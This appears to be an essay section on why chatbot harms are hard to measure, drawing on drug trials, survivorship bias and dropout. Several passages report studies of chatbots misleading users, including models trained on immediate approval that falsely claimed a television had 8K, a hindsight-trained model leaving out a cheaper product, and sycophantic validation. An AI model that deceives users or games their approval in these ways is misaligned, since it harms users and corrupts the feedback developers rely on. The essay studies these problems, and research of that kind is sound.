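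Another trial, VICTOR, gave rofecoxib or placebo to people who had been treated for bowel cancer. Its researchers worried that APPROVe's 14-day rule might distort the results, so they also counted events for two years after the trial closed. *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (Kerr, Dunn and colleagues, 2007) reports 16 thrombotic events on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo under that rule, a relative risk of 2.66. The median treatment had lasted only 7.4 months, which is hard to reconcile with a risk that starts at 18 months. The longer follow-up added 6 events on rofecoxib and 8 on placebo, and the relative risk fell to 1.50, which was no longer statistically significant.

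A longer follow-up window can make a real harm harder to see. If a drug stops causing heart attacks soon after people stop taking it, each extra month adds heart attacks it didn't cause to both groups and moves the ratio between them towards 1. With longer follow-up, the surplus of events on rofecoxib grew from 16 to 25 in APPROVe and shrank from 9 to 7 in VICTOR. Neither trial is large enough to settle how long the danger lasts after people stop taking the drug, but both show why analysts should report events during exposure separately from those afterwards.

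### Why it took five years

If the risk rose within months, latency can't explain why the drug stayed on sale for more than five years. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a painkiller. VIGOR's result also had another possible explanation. Bresalier and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 23 earlier trials, with more than 28,000 patients, that found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. The analysis covered about 14,000 patient-years, or roughly six months per patient. Bresalier and colleagues thought the short treatment might explain the difference from APPROVe, partly because they had seen no added risk in APPROVe's first 18 months. That argument is weaker after the correction, and differences in the patients, the doses or the events counted may matter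 as much.

Someone with the right records could probably have found rofecoxib's cardiovascular harm sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used the records of British family doctors, which hold prescriptions and diagnoses for the same people. They tested whether rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure were more likely to have been taking the drug just before the event than in earlier three-month periods. Data from the first two years after launch were enough to show that they were, with a ratio of 3.94. A second method, which compared these patients with similar users who had no such event, needed three years of data and gave a ratio of 1.46.

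The early figure is probably too high. Prescriptions of a new drug tend to rise, so people are more likely to be taking it in a later period than an earlier one, whether or not it harms them. The researchers also knew in 2026 which drug and which diseases to examine. An analyst in 2001 would have had to pick rofecoxib and heart attacks out of thousands of possible drug-disease pairs, although VIGOR's results were a strong hint.

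### Benefits that arrived late

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) began in 1983 with 1,441 young people who had type 1 diabetes. Half received the usual care of the time, and the other half tried to keep their blood sugar close to normal with an insulin pump or at least three injections a day. Within the first year, damage to the retina got worse in 13.1% of the intensive group and 7.6% of the usual-care group. But by the end of the trial in 1993, after an average of 6.5 years, intensive treatment had greatly reduced eye damage compared with usual care.

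The trial could not settle whether the treatment protected the heart. The intensive group had 41% fewer heart and artery problems, but participants were 27 on average at the start and had so few cases that chance could explain the difference. In 1993 the researchers offered intensive treatment to everyone, and they kept following both groups in a study called EDIC. Blood sugar in the two groups soon became almost the same, but the earlier difference in treatment was still preventing cardiovascular disease a decade later. *Intensive Diabetes Treatment and Cardiovascular Disease in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes* (Nathan, Cleary and colleagues, 2005) reported that after an average of 17 years, the disease had affected 31 people in the original intensive group and 52 in the other, a 42% reduction in risk that chance was unlikely to explain.

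The harms of cancer screening also come before its benefits. False alarms and injuries from follow-up tests occur within weeks, while a death that screening prevents would often have happened years later. Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2013), in *Time Lag to Benefit After Screening for Breast and Colorectal Cancer*, combined the results of several large trials. It took 10.7 years for screening to prevent one death from breast cancer per 1,000 people screened, and 10.3 years to prevent one from bowel cancer.

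In a Norwegian trial of bowel screening, the result depended on the length of follow-up. Doctors examined the lower bowel once with a flexible camera and removed any polyps, some of which would have become cancers. After seven years, people offered screening had had as many bowel cancers as people who weren't. After about eleven years, they had had 20% fewer. Screening raises the early count because it finds existing cancers immediately, while its effect on new cancers takes years to appear. A researcher with seven years of data could reasonably have reported that screening did not prevent bowel cancer.

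### Harm to people who never took the drug

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. A Chicago trial published in 1953 found that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. The mothers and their babies seemed to tolerate it well.

In 1971 Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer published *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, a study of eight young women with a cancer that doctors almost never saw at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy women born at about the same time in the same hospitals. The FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy that year. The cancer appeared about two decades after the exposure, and in the daughters of the women who were given the drug, so doctors could have tracked the mothers' health for life without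 detecting the harm.

Eight cases were enough to reveal the link to DES because the cancer was so rare. DES also caused much more common problems, which no doctor could have recognised from individual patients. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, found infertility in 33.3% of exposed daughters and 15.5% of unexposed ones. The cancer affects roughly one exposed daughter in a thousand, so there were well over a hundred additional cases of infertility for each case of the cancer. Researchers could measure this increase because they had lists of exposed and unexposed families, some of them from the 1953 trial.

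### How often problems surface after approval

Vioxx and DES are famous because they went badly wrong, so they are poor evidence of how a typical drug fares. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked all 222 new drugs approved in that period. By early 2017, 71 (32%) had had at least one safety event: a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice from the FDA. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

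Only three of the events were withdrawals for safety reasons, about 1% of the drugs. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a figure of around 4% for new drugs generally. Most of the other drugs with safety events stayed on sale because doctors still thought them worth using, so a safety event doesn't mean that approval was a mistake. The 4.2 years includes reporting delay and the time regulators took to decide, as well as latency. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, the FDA received VIGOR's data on rofecoxib in June 2000, and the label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. Still, a third of the drugs needed a serious new warning or notice after passing trials far more demanding than any testing a chatbot gets before release.

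### Does the comparison with drugs hold?

A 25-milligram tablet of rofecoxib was the same product in 2004 as in 1999, so each year of data added evidence about the same drug. But GPT-4o changed repeatedly while people were using it. To run a three-year trial like APPROVe on a chatbot, a developer would have to keep one version unchanged long after its other users had moved to newer ones.

The DCCT suggests a partial solution to this problem. Its intensive treatment was a policy of keeping blood sugar near normal, which patients followed by adjusting their insulin from day to day. A developer could similarly test a policy that outlasts any single model, such as whether the chatbot remembers past conversations or how readily it contradicts the user. The result would apply to later models that carried out the policy in much the same way.

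Doses are harder to translate from medicine to AI. The British prescription files listed the strength and number of tablets, but Moslemzadeh and colleagues still had to fill gaps, for example by assuming 28 days' use where the duration was missing. A developer has a more exact record of exposure than a pharmacist, including each word and when it appeared, but has no unit for adding it up. The woman who cancelled her home insurance got the whole harmful dose in one reply. Counting messages or hours would class her as a heavy user because of a thousand later messages about recipes, which added nothing to that dose. Random assignment avoids part of the problem, because researchers can compare everyone offered one version with everyone offered another, however much each person used it.

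The British study also depended on records that listed both a patient's prescriptions and their heart attacks. No such record links a person's chats to their later debts, divorces or exam results, and many people would object to one. In this respect developers are in a worse position than drug companies were in 1999. Most of the harms people fear from chatbots also happen to many people who never use one. Like heart attacks and infertility, and unlike a rare cancer, they require a comparison group to show whether they have become more common.

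The time lags in medicine reflect how polyps grow and arteries narrow, so a developer can't use the 4.2 years for drugs to estimate how long bad financial advice takes to do damage. But the rules about counting don't depend on biology, so developers can apply them. A developer can count benefits and harms up to the same date, choose that date before seeing any results, and keep counting after people stop using the product.

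EDIC's method is also easy to copy. After a six-week A/B test, a developer usually gives the winning version to everyone. If it keeps the list of who had which version, it can compare the two groups again a year later. The groups would differ by only six weeks of exposure, rather than the DCCT's six and a half years, so the comparison would reveal only large or lasting effects.

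## How do people who leave the data bias what remains?

A year after an A/B test, some users in both groups will have closed their accounts or stopped logging in. If they left for reasons unrelated to how the model affected them, such as a new employer that blocks it, the remaining users are a smaller but still representative sample. Statisticians call dropout *informative* when it is related to the outcome, which makes the remaining users unrepresentative. Judging the whole group by those who remain is then an error called *survivorship bias*. Informative dropout differs from ending follow-up on a fixed date, which cuts everyone off alike, because it removes some kinds of people more than others.

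Suppose a chatbot harms 200 of its 1,000 users, or 20%. If the harm drives people away, half of the harmed users might leave, along with 10% of the others. A perfect survey of those who remain would find harm in 12%. But if the harm is dependence on the chatbot, the people it harms are the least likely to leave. If only 5% of them leave, along with 40% of the others, the same survey would find harm in 28%.

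| | Harm drives people away | Harm is dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed users who stay | 100 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Other users who stay | 720 of 800 | 480 of 800 |
| Harm among those who stay | 100 of 820 (12%) | 190 of 670 (28%) |
| Possible harm rate, given only the number who left | 10% to 28% | 19% to 52% |

The size of the error depends on a single ratio:

odds of harm among those who stay = true odds × (share of harmed who stay ÷ share of others who stay)

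The true odds of harm are 200 to 800, or 0.25. When harm drives people away, the formula gives odds of 0.25 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.14, which is a harm rate of 12%. The total number of people who leave does not by itself change the measured rate. If 90% of both groups left, the harm rate among the remaining 100 users would still be 20%.

The last row of the table shows the case where the developer knows how many people left but nothing else about them. Its two ranges run from the result if none of the leavers were harmed to the result if all of them were. Both ranges contain the true value, but they are too wide to be of much use.

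The two columns could also represent two equally harmful versions of a chatbot in an A/B test. A developer that surveyed only the remaining users would think the version that drives harmed people away was less than half as harmful as the other. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it makes the groups alike only at the start of the test.

### Abraham Wald's missing bombers

In the best-known story about survivorship bias, set in 1943, the US military wants to armour its bombers on the fuselage, where the returning planes have the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald tells the officers to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there did not come back.

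Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found "very little evidence for the best bits" of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and describe no argument with officers. Casselman later learned of a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that supports the core of the story. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes, and that Wald devised ways to estimate how vulnerable each part was. Casselman slightly overstates when he writes that Wald says nothing about what the military should do, since Wald notes in one memorandum that such results "can be used as guides for locating protective armor". CNA, the research organisation that published the memoranda in 1980, says analysts used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

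The memoranda, collected as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, explain how to draw conclusions about planes that nobody can inspect. In one invented example, 400 bombers set out and 359 return, of which 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumes that enemy fire caused all the losses and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, however many it has already taken. The 68 planes that returned with one hit are then a fraction q of all the planes that took exactly one, so 68/q planes must have taken one hit. By the same reasoning, 29/q² took two, and so on. These numbers have to add up to the 400 planes that set out:

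240 + 68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 400

The solution is a q of about 0.85, so about 15% of hits bring down a plane. Wald then compares the parts of the plane. The engines make up 27% of the exposed area and should receive about 27% of the hits, but they have only 19% of the holes in the returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.85 × 19/27, or about 61%, so about 39% of engine hits bring down a plane. The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but only 5% of hits there do so.

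For his analysis, Wald needed two facts that he couldn't get from the returning planes: how many planes set out, and where hits land on all planes, including those shot down. He pointed out that if the returning planes have holes in only one area, either the enemy never hits the other areas or every hit to them is fatal, and the holes can't show which. He suggested finding out by studying the spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane.

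A developer can use its account database to count how many people started using its chatbot, but it doesn't know how often each kind of harm happens across all users, including those who left. If none of the remaining users reports a gambling problem, the developer can't tell whether the chatbot causes none or the people who develop one leave.

### Why waiting longer can make it worse

Financial researchers can measure survivorship bias directly because they can find the records of investment funds that no longer exist. Companies often close mutual funds that perform poorly or merge them into other funds, so a database of only the funds still open makes past returns look better than they were.

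*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 US share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared. The vanished funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. A working paper of the same name (Carhart, 1997) lists earlier estimates of 0.2 to 1.4 points a year, which differ partly because the researchers used different databases and measures of return.

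The bias grows with the length of the sample because companies tend to judge a fund on several years of results. Each year's return therefore affects several decisions about whether to keep the fund open, and a one-year sample covers only one of them.

A developer who tracks users for three years instead of one gives slow harms more time to appear, but also gives harmed users more time to leave. If the developer studies only the accounts that are still active, these departures can cancel out the benefit of the longer window. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided a similar problem by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged.

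### How much can a small loss matter?

Medical trials keep in much closer touch with their participants than chatbot companies do with their users, but the few people they lose can still matter. *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up* (Akl, Briel and colleagues, 2012), a review known as LOST-IT, examined 235 trial reports from five leading medical journals. Each trial had found a statistically significant effect on an outcome that matters to patients, such as death. Of the 235 reports, 191 acknowledged losing participants, and the median loss was 6%.

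A loss of 6% can change a trial's result when the outcome is also rare, as it often was in these trials. Researchers typically lost one participant for every four who had the outcome being counted. Akl and colleagues took the 160 trials whose results stayed significant when they left out the missing people, and recalculated each one under various assumptions about what had happened to those people. Under the assumptions they considered plausible, between 0% and 33% of the trials lost significance. In the worst case, where everyone missing from the treatment group had the bad outcome and nobody missing from the control group did, 58% lost significance.

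Under the plausible assumptions, missing people had bad outcomes up to five times as often as the others. That figure came from HIV treatment programmes in Africa, where researchers traced patients who had stopped coming and found that their death rate was five times that of the patients who had stayed.

The 33% is the highest figure from a range of assumptions, and a result that loses significance may still be correct, so the figure does not estimate how many trials reached the wrong conclusion.

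*Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* (Fong, Ford and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to 117 more recent trials. The median loss to follow-up was 2%, and between 2% and 16% of the trials were no longer statistically significant. These trials lost fewer people, but the assumptions were also milder, since Fong and colleagues assumed that missing people had bad outcomes at most three times as often as those who stayed. None of the 117 reports compared the people who were lost with those who stayed, although the trial researchers had data on both groups from the start of the trial.

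In *LOST to follow-up Information in Trials (LOST-IT)*, the protocol for their review, Akl, Briel and colleagues (2009) noted that earlier studies had found no significant link between the number of people a trial loses and the size of the effect it reports. They doubted that this made the losses harmless, because patients lost to follow-up often do worse than others. One of their explanations was that the bias runs in different directions in different trials, so averaging over many trials would hide it.

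### Who stops using chatbots?

In *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) combined 41 trials of mental-health chatbots and found that about 22% of the people assigned to a chatbot dropped out, a higher rate than in the control groups. Most of these chatbots followed fixed rules, so the figure may not hold for products like ChatGPT.

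A trial in Hong Kong shows how dropouts can make a product look better than it is. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, assigned 140 people to a rule-based chatbot with ten short sessions and 145 to a waiting list. At the last follow-up, 102 people remained in the chatbot group and 132 on the waiting list. The people who left had been more depressed and anxious at the start. Their initial anxiety scores averaged 11.2 out of 21, compared with 7.3 for those who stayed.

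The chatbot group's average anxiety score was 8.3 at the start and 6.4 among the people still answering at the end, a fall of 1.9 points. In the researchers' statistical model, which also used the earlier answers of people who left, the estimated fall was 1.3 points. By the simple averages, the chatbot group ended slightly less anxious than the waiting list (6.4 against 6.7), but in the model it ended slightly more anxious (7.0 against 6.9). Both differences are too small to show which group did better. The model can't correct for people who got worse after their last answer and left for that reason, and Tong and colleagues did not ask anyone why they had withdrawn.

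Other trials don't show the same pattern. Jabir and colleagues found that people with more severe symptoms were more likely to leave in two of the six shorter trials where researchers checked, and in none of the six longer ones. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, a trial of the chatbot Woebot with 70 participants, 31% of the control group and 9% of the chatbot group dropped out. The researchers found no significant difference at the start between those who left and those who stayed, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one. These trials therefore don't give developers a standard correction for dropout.

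Outside trials, some people stop using AI because they feel it is harming them, and others because they no longer need it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined why teenagers quit Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. One quit after realising they had spent a whole summer talking to AI. Others drifted away once they had new people to talk to, and some were annoyed by the app's censorship. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) adds that people who use AI to learn English informally can give it up quietly, because no teacher or exam requires them to continue.

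There is also some evidence that some harmed users stay. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants described the relationship as a drug they could not quit, and ten of the 16 were still in one. But the researchers recruited partly through online communities for these apps, where people who have left are probably harder to find.

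A product's failures don't reliably drive people away. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students who ran into inconsistent answers kept using ChatGPT for longer, and one persisted through 141 turns of errors. The link between inconsistent answers and longer use may partly exist because students who stay longer have more time to run into errors.

Losing the people who leave can also make little difference to the results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice, and 108 of them, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. A developer's usage log would no longer have included those people, but the study's main conclusions were the same with and without them. This comparison covers only people who answered the second survey, so it can't rule out bias from those who didn't.

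### People who are missing without having left

Many people keep using a chatbot but never rate it or answer a survey. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 81% of those who finished the questionnaire used chatbots daily, compared with 29% of those who gave up partway. The two groups were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT, which suggests that the overrepresentation of heavy users did little to distort the results. But only 20 of the people who gave up had rated ChatGPT, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

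Other users answer but don't recognise that they have been harmed, including satisfied users whose beliefs the chatbot has distorted. This can turn an overestimate of harm into an underestimate. If the 190 dependent users in the invented example don't recognise their dependence as harm, a survey of the remaining 670 users will show a harm rate of 0% instead of 28%. Relatives sometimes notice harm that the user misses. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which gathered 185 reports, had a separate form for parents, siblings, partners and others to describe what had happened to someone else.

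A user who has died can't answer a survey or file a report, so the developer may never learn of the death unless a relative or an official contacts the company.

Some of the people a chatbot affects have never used it, just as the daughters harmed by DES never took the drug. The burst pipe in the home of the woman who had cancelled her insurance could also have ruined a downstairs neighbour's ceiling. If her old policy covered damage to other people's property, the chatbot's advice would have cost the neighbour money, and even a survey of every past and present user would miss him.

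## Do users' immediate ratings predict how they fare later?

Even if a developer lost no users and every user rated every reply, the ratings would record only how people felt at the time. The woman who cancelled her home insurance, for example, gave an honest thumbs-up thirteen months before the pipe burst. To infer later effects from ratings, the developer has to assume that the answers people like today also leave them better off next year.

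Researchers have tested in several ways whether immediate ratings predict how users fare later. A British team asked the same people to rate a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Researchers at Anthropic compared users' ratings with signs of harm in the same conversations. A group at Princeton trained chatbots on ratings that customers, usually simulated, gave either before or after learning how a purchase had turned out.

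### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's liking for warm, sociable chatbots lasts. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. They made the versions by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations at different strengths. The coldest version behaved like a formal tool, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and talked about itself. Kirk and colleagues call the warm versions relationship-seeking and the cold ones relationship-avoiding.

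Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal and emotional topics or about British politics. After each conversation, they rated the version from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. A developer who compared the two after a single conversation would have overestimated the gap in the twentieth session nearly threefold.

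Helpfulness ratings were much more stable, and the warm and cold versions scored almost the same throughout the month. The first day's ratings therefore predicted how helpful people would later find the chatbot, but were a poor guide to how engaging they would find it.

The repeated ratings partly corrected the first impression, as participants found the warm chatbots less engaging over time without being told to expect it. A developer could look for the same change by comparing the same users' first and twentieth ratings, but few ordinary users would stay long enough to rate a chatbot twenty times. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants, and 91% of those who started the conversations finished the study, a rate that did not differ between chatbot versions.

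Participants seemed to grow more attached to the chatbots even as they found them less appealing. Each Friday, they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This *separation distress* averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month for everyone, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may be a reaction to the end of the study rather than steady growth in attachment. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

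People who had used a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points more likely to say, at the end of the study, that they would seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study of 1,506 people who used the chatbot only once, its warmth had no clear effect on this intention a month later. If such intentions lead people to come back, a developer who relies on return visits could mistake growing attachment for satisfaction.

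Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects in either direction. Relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. The early enthusiasm for warm chatbots therefore didn't indicate a lasting benefit or harm to wellbeing, at least within four weeks.

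Conversation topic showed a clearer mismatch between early ratings and later emotional health. People who talked about emotional matters liked their first conversations more than people who talked about politics, but after a month their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check for harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had used the chatbot once, in a one-day study. The politics group was doing better than the single-use group, and the emotional group was doing about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than causing harm. But the researchers did not assign people at random to the one-day and four-week studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

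### High ratings for conversations that may mislead

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations in which the chatbot could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Confirming a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them could distort beliefs. Declaring a user's partner "toxic" could distort value judgments, if the user accepts that verdict without thinking it through. In one pattern that could distort actions, the chatbot wrote the user's every message to a romantic interest, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it.

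Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 ordinary conversations (0.076%) in a separate sample of 1.5 million from one week in December 2025.

Potential for distortion doesn't always lead to harm. A shy person, for example, may be glad of a script for asking someone out and never regret using it. The researchers therefore also searched the conversations for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user thanking Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, or saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent.

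| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a judgment or taken an action against their own values | Well below average |

Users who don't recognise a harm don't complain about it. In the sample of ordinary conversations, most users who had adopted a false belief continued to express it rather than regret it. People who regretted sending a message knew that something had gone wrong.

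The difference comes partly from the method. The researchers often identified distorted actions by looking for regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Similarly, they identified false beliefs partly by looking for users who sounded convinced, so the comparison can't show how harm affects ratings in general.

The study could detect harm only if it showed within the same conversation. For privacy reasons, the software examined each conversation without the user's other chats or any information about their life afterwards. Suppose a man sends his sister an angry message that Claude wrote for him. If she replies within minutes and he returns to the same chat to say he regrets it, the software can record a distorted action. But if she stops speaking to him and he only realises why at Christmas, the conversation stays in the data as harmless, along with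 any thumbs-up he gave it.

In this study, F(h) in the coverage formula is the share of harms that appear before the user leaves the chat for good. The researchers found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates.

The ratings also lack a *counterfactual*, which here would be a record of how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may click thumbs-up a lot in general. The researchers found the same pattern across all subject areas, so differences between subjects, such as personal conversations and programming, don't fully explain the high ratings. But users within a subject area can also differ in how often they click thumbs-up.

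*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing comparison by studying how people respond to sycophantic and less sycophantic AI. People preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, although it made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. The study measured only intentions, so it doesn't show whether any friendships ended.

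### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown outcomes by inventing situations in which they could calculate how well each user's decision turned out.

They distinguish two ways of judging a conversation. After talking to a chatbot, a user has certain beliefs about the world, some of which come from the chatbot. The *foresight value* of the conversation is the benefit the user expects from it, given those beliefs. The *hindsight value* is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts, without relying on what the chatbot told the user:

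foresight value = average benefit over the situations the user thinks likely

hindsight value = average benefit over the situations an independent model thinks likely

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic, but excess optimism doesn't raise the hindsight value. When the woman cancelled her insurance, she was thinking about the money she would save and hardly about floods. An actuary with figures on burst pipes would have expected less benefit from the same decision.

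In the main experiment, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for help with a purchase. One customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot knows that television A costs $1,860 and has 8K, that C costs $1,438 and has 8K, and that B costs $1,010 but its description doesn't mention resolution. Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision as follows and call the score *true utility*:

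- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

Television C therefore scores 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest, so the customer chose B.

The training was a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Liang and colleagues replaced the human with a larger AI model. This simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service it preferred. They used 10,000 such comparisons to train a *reward model* to predict which conversation the customer would prefer, then repeatedly adjusted the chatbot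 so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. In the hindsight version, the simulated customer compared the shops only after learning whether its purchase had the required feature.

As training on immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers' average satisfaction rose to 0.97 and their true utility fell to −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. They would have been much better off buying nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Training on immediate feedback also reduced true utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

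The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, with 100 using each. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
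| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings didn't show which chatbot was better. Liang and colleagues found that users of the hindsight-trained chatbot who gave higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases, but they found no significant link among users of the other chatbot. Whether immediate ratings predict outcomes may therefore depend on how a model was trained, so a developer that found they did for one model couldn't assume they would for the next.

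The experiment took about five minutes, and participants didn't keep the televisions or pay for them. It shows that people change their ratings when they learn something the chatbot had hidden, but it didn't measure how they feel after living with a bad decision for a year.

Simulated customers may not choose as real people would. Liang and colleagues checked theirs against people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten, and 95% of the purchase decisions matched. AI judges do worse in some other tasks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared pairs of improved answers, one written with the help of user feedback and one without it. In most settings an AI judge preferred the answer written without feedback, although such answers fixed fewer of the targeted problems.

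Simulating outcomes is harder than simulating a customer's opinion. In the shopping experiment, the researchers had written the product descriptions, so they could look up the correct outcome in a table, but no such table exists for burst pipes or marriages. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can be useful, because a chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by misleading the user. When they simulated outcomes with a smaller, less accurate model, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. But if the simulation omits a type of harm, training won't penalize a chatbot for causing it. If no simulated customer ever had a flood, hindsight training would also reward the advice to cancel the insurance.

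The paper illustrates this with a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them for $950 and B had them for $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only A. The customer bought A and could confirm afterwards that it had the right racks, but never found out about B. Training had discouraged false claims about the product the customer bought, because these could be discovered in hindsight, but it did not stop the chatbot from leaving out a cheaper alternative that remained unknown to the customer.

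Liang and colleagues also calculated how much a longer period of hindsight helps. They divide the time after a conversation into steps, and an effect counts γ times as much for each step of delay, where γ is slightly below 1. If the rater sees the outcomes up to step N, starting from step 0, the unseen outcomes can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

times the largest possible difference in a single step. This limit gets smaller as N grows, but only slowly if later effects matter nearly as much as early ones. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, all the months together could be worth up to 100 times the largest monthly difference. After seven months of hindsight, the unseen months could still be worth 93 times that difference. In practice most conversations have no effects that last for years, so the real error will usually be much smaller than this limit.

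### How training on approval can widen the gap

Misleading ratings give a developer wrong beliefs about its model. If the developer also trains on those ratings, it can make the model worse in ways that the ratings don't show.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day about saving money, giving 200 breezy answers and 800 careful ones. Users like 90% of the breezy answers and 80% of the careful ones. One in 50 breezy answers later costs the user a lot of money, compared with one in 500 careful answers. The developer then trains the chatbot on users' approval, and it starts giving 900 breezy answers a day.

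| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Breezy answers per day | 200 | 900 |
| Careful answers per day | 800 | 100 |
| Users who approve | 82% | 89% |
| Users per day who will later lose a lot of money | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The number of people harmed more than triples. If the losses take a year to appear, a developer whose data end after six weeks sees only the rise in approval. Even a developer that had measured the harm in a long, careful study would now be wrong, because its figure of 5.6 came from an earlier version of the chatbot.

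This happens only if the answers people prefer also do more harm later. If users had preferred the careful answers, the same training would have reduced the harm. For many questions, users probably do rate the better answer higher. Someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, for example, can try the suggested correction before rating it.

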